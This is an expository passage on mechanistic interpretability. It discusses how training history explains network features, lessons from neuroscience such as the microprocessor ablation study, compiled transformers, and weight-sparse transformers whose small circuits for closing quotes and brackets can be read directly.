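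Training can also explain features of a network that the task leaves open. The weights of the network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied show how it adds modulo 113 using circles of five frequencies, but not why it has those five. Because 113 is prime, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other without changing the task, so the task doesn't favour these five. The reason must lie in details such as the random starting weights and the training examples. Ding, Guo and colleagues studied such networks as if they were ecosystems and found that circles with different frequencies compete during training.

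Watching a network learn can also reveal a mechanism before it affects behaviour. Sheppard and colleagues describe a transformer, trained without their penalty, that learned its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but could not solve new ones until about step 79,000, when its accuracy on them rose suddenly. The regular patterns behind the final solution had been forming gradually inside the network and were faintly visible much earlier.

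A network's training history can't replace experiments on the finished network, because what a component does now depends on the present weights, however they arose. Some attention heads also change roles during training. History is most useful for suggesting hypotheses and for explaining why a network has a part that its current task doesn't seem to need.

Biologists have to reconstruct most of evolution from fossils and living species, but interpretability researchers can save checkpoints of a network as often as they like during training. They can then restart training from any checkpoint with one thing changed. This is practical for small models, but few people outside the companies that train the largest models have the checkpoints or the computing power to do it with those.

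### Complete access is not enough

The ability to repeat training is one reason networks are easier to study than brains. We also know a network's architecture and every one of its weights, and we can carry out any experiment we like on it with complete precision. Kästner and Crook argue that because networks are so much easier to study, neuroscientists' lack of a full account of how the brain works is not a strong reason to doubt that their methods will work on networks.

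An animal changes between trials and may not survive the experiment. A network can process the same sentence a thousand times from exactly the same starting state, and researchers can undo any damage by reloading the original weights. Methods such as path patching depend on this repeatability.

Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how far such advantages go in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, and treated three video games as its behaviours. They could record and alter everything, and they already knew how the chip worked. In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still ran. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*.

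Removing a certain transistor from a chip may stop *Donkey Kong* from running but not another game, because the two programs happen to use the chip differently. The chip has no parts for particular games. Its transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. A neuroscientist who interpreted this result as they would a similar one from a brain might mistakenly conclude that the transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong*.

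Disabling parts can therefore mislead us even about a system that engineers built from well-separated parts. The chip does not compensate for its losses the way language models often do, so self-repair can't explain this. The mistake is to ask how the transistors contribute to a game, when asking how they contribute to an operation such as addition would lead to the right parts. An interpretability researcher makes the same mistake by ablating heads on three tasks and naming each head after the task where performance drops most.

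Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, find that researchers in both AI interpretability and neuroscience often stop once they have located a part that affects a behaviour. In one case, experiments located factual knowledge in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but this turned out to be a poor guide to which layers to edit to change a fact. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain regions were involved in speech, but understood those regions better only after someone proposed the steps needed to process speech. Vilas and colleagues therefore recommend studying the steps and the parts together, so that findings about each can be used to correct the other.

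Jonas and Kording could tell that it was a mistake to call some transistors *Donkey Kong* transistors because they could check against the chip's design. An ordinary trained network has no such design to check against.

### Networks made to be read

Kästner and Crook mention another advantage over neuroscience, which is that researchers can build networks that are easier to study. Lindner and colleagues' *Tracr* (2023) is a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. A programmer writes the steps in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLPs can do, and the compiler calculates weights that carry out those steps. Because the network's design was chosen, the role of each part is known in advance, and researchers can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

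Compiling a network from a program requires knowing the algorithm already, and nobody can write a program that predicts ordinary text as well as a language model does. Compiled weights are also much tidier than trained ones, so a method could succeed on them and fail on trained networks. The 84 small transformers that Khan and colleagues used to test AI agents are a compromise, since programs determined the roles of their components but the weights were learned through training.

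In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI let training find the algorithm but restricted the number of connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. This limit resembles the penalties on connections that separated the parts of evolved networks, but it is fixed rather than one penalty among others.

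They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything outside it with its average activity. At the same level of task performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact sparse model badly harmed its performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

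One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the network produces. The two neurons and the parts of the head that the circuit uses have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so one can check nearly everything else they might be doing.

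A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. In an example with invented numbers, each open bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the cut-off is 0.2. A nested list with two open brackets among eight tokens has an average of 0.25, so the model correctly closes both. With two among 40 tokens, the average is 0.05, and the model closes one. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, and the full model did fail on long lists.

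This is much closer to an engineer's understanding of a machine than most accounts of trained networks are. But Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, and still spent about a day on each. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable. A larger model can make up for some of the loss, but they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the researchers do not expect them ever to match the best models.

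Sparsity does not make every part easy to understand either. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without first choosing a task. For each weight, a language model wrote a short rule describing where in a text the weight matters. The researchers then switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, the places it left out could account for at most 25%, and it had to keep working on new text.

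| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues, trained on code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same architecture, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

In the two models trained on stories, which give the fairest comparison, sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable rule about sixfold. Most of the weights that remained in the sparse models still had no reliable rule, though the share was higher, roughly one in four, among those with a larger effect on the model's predictions. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, so a researcher would still have to find out what the weight does.

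It is unclear how much a sparse model can teach us about the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues have tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate between their activity at each layer, but their results are preliminary. The bracket circuit provides some encouragement, because the long lists that confused the sparse model also confused dense models of similar ability. Those dense models may average over the text in the same way, or they may fail for another reason. Researchers could test this by looking for the averaging step inside them.
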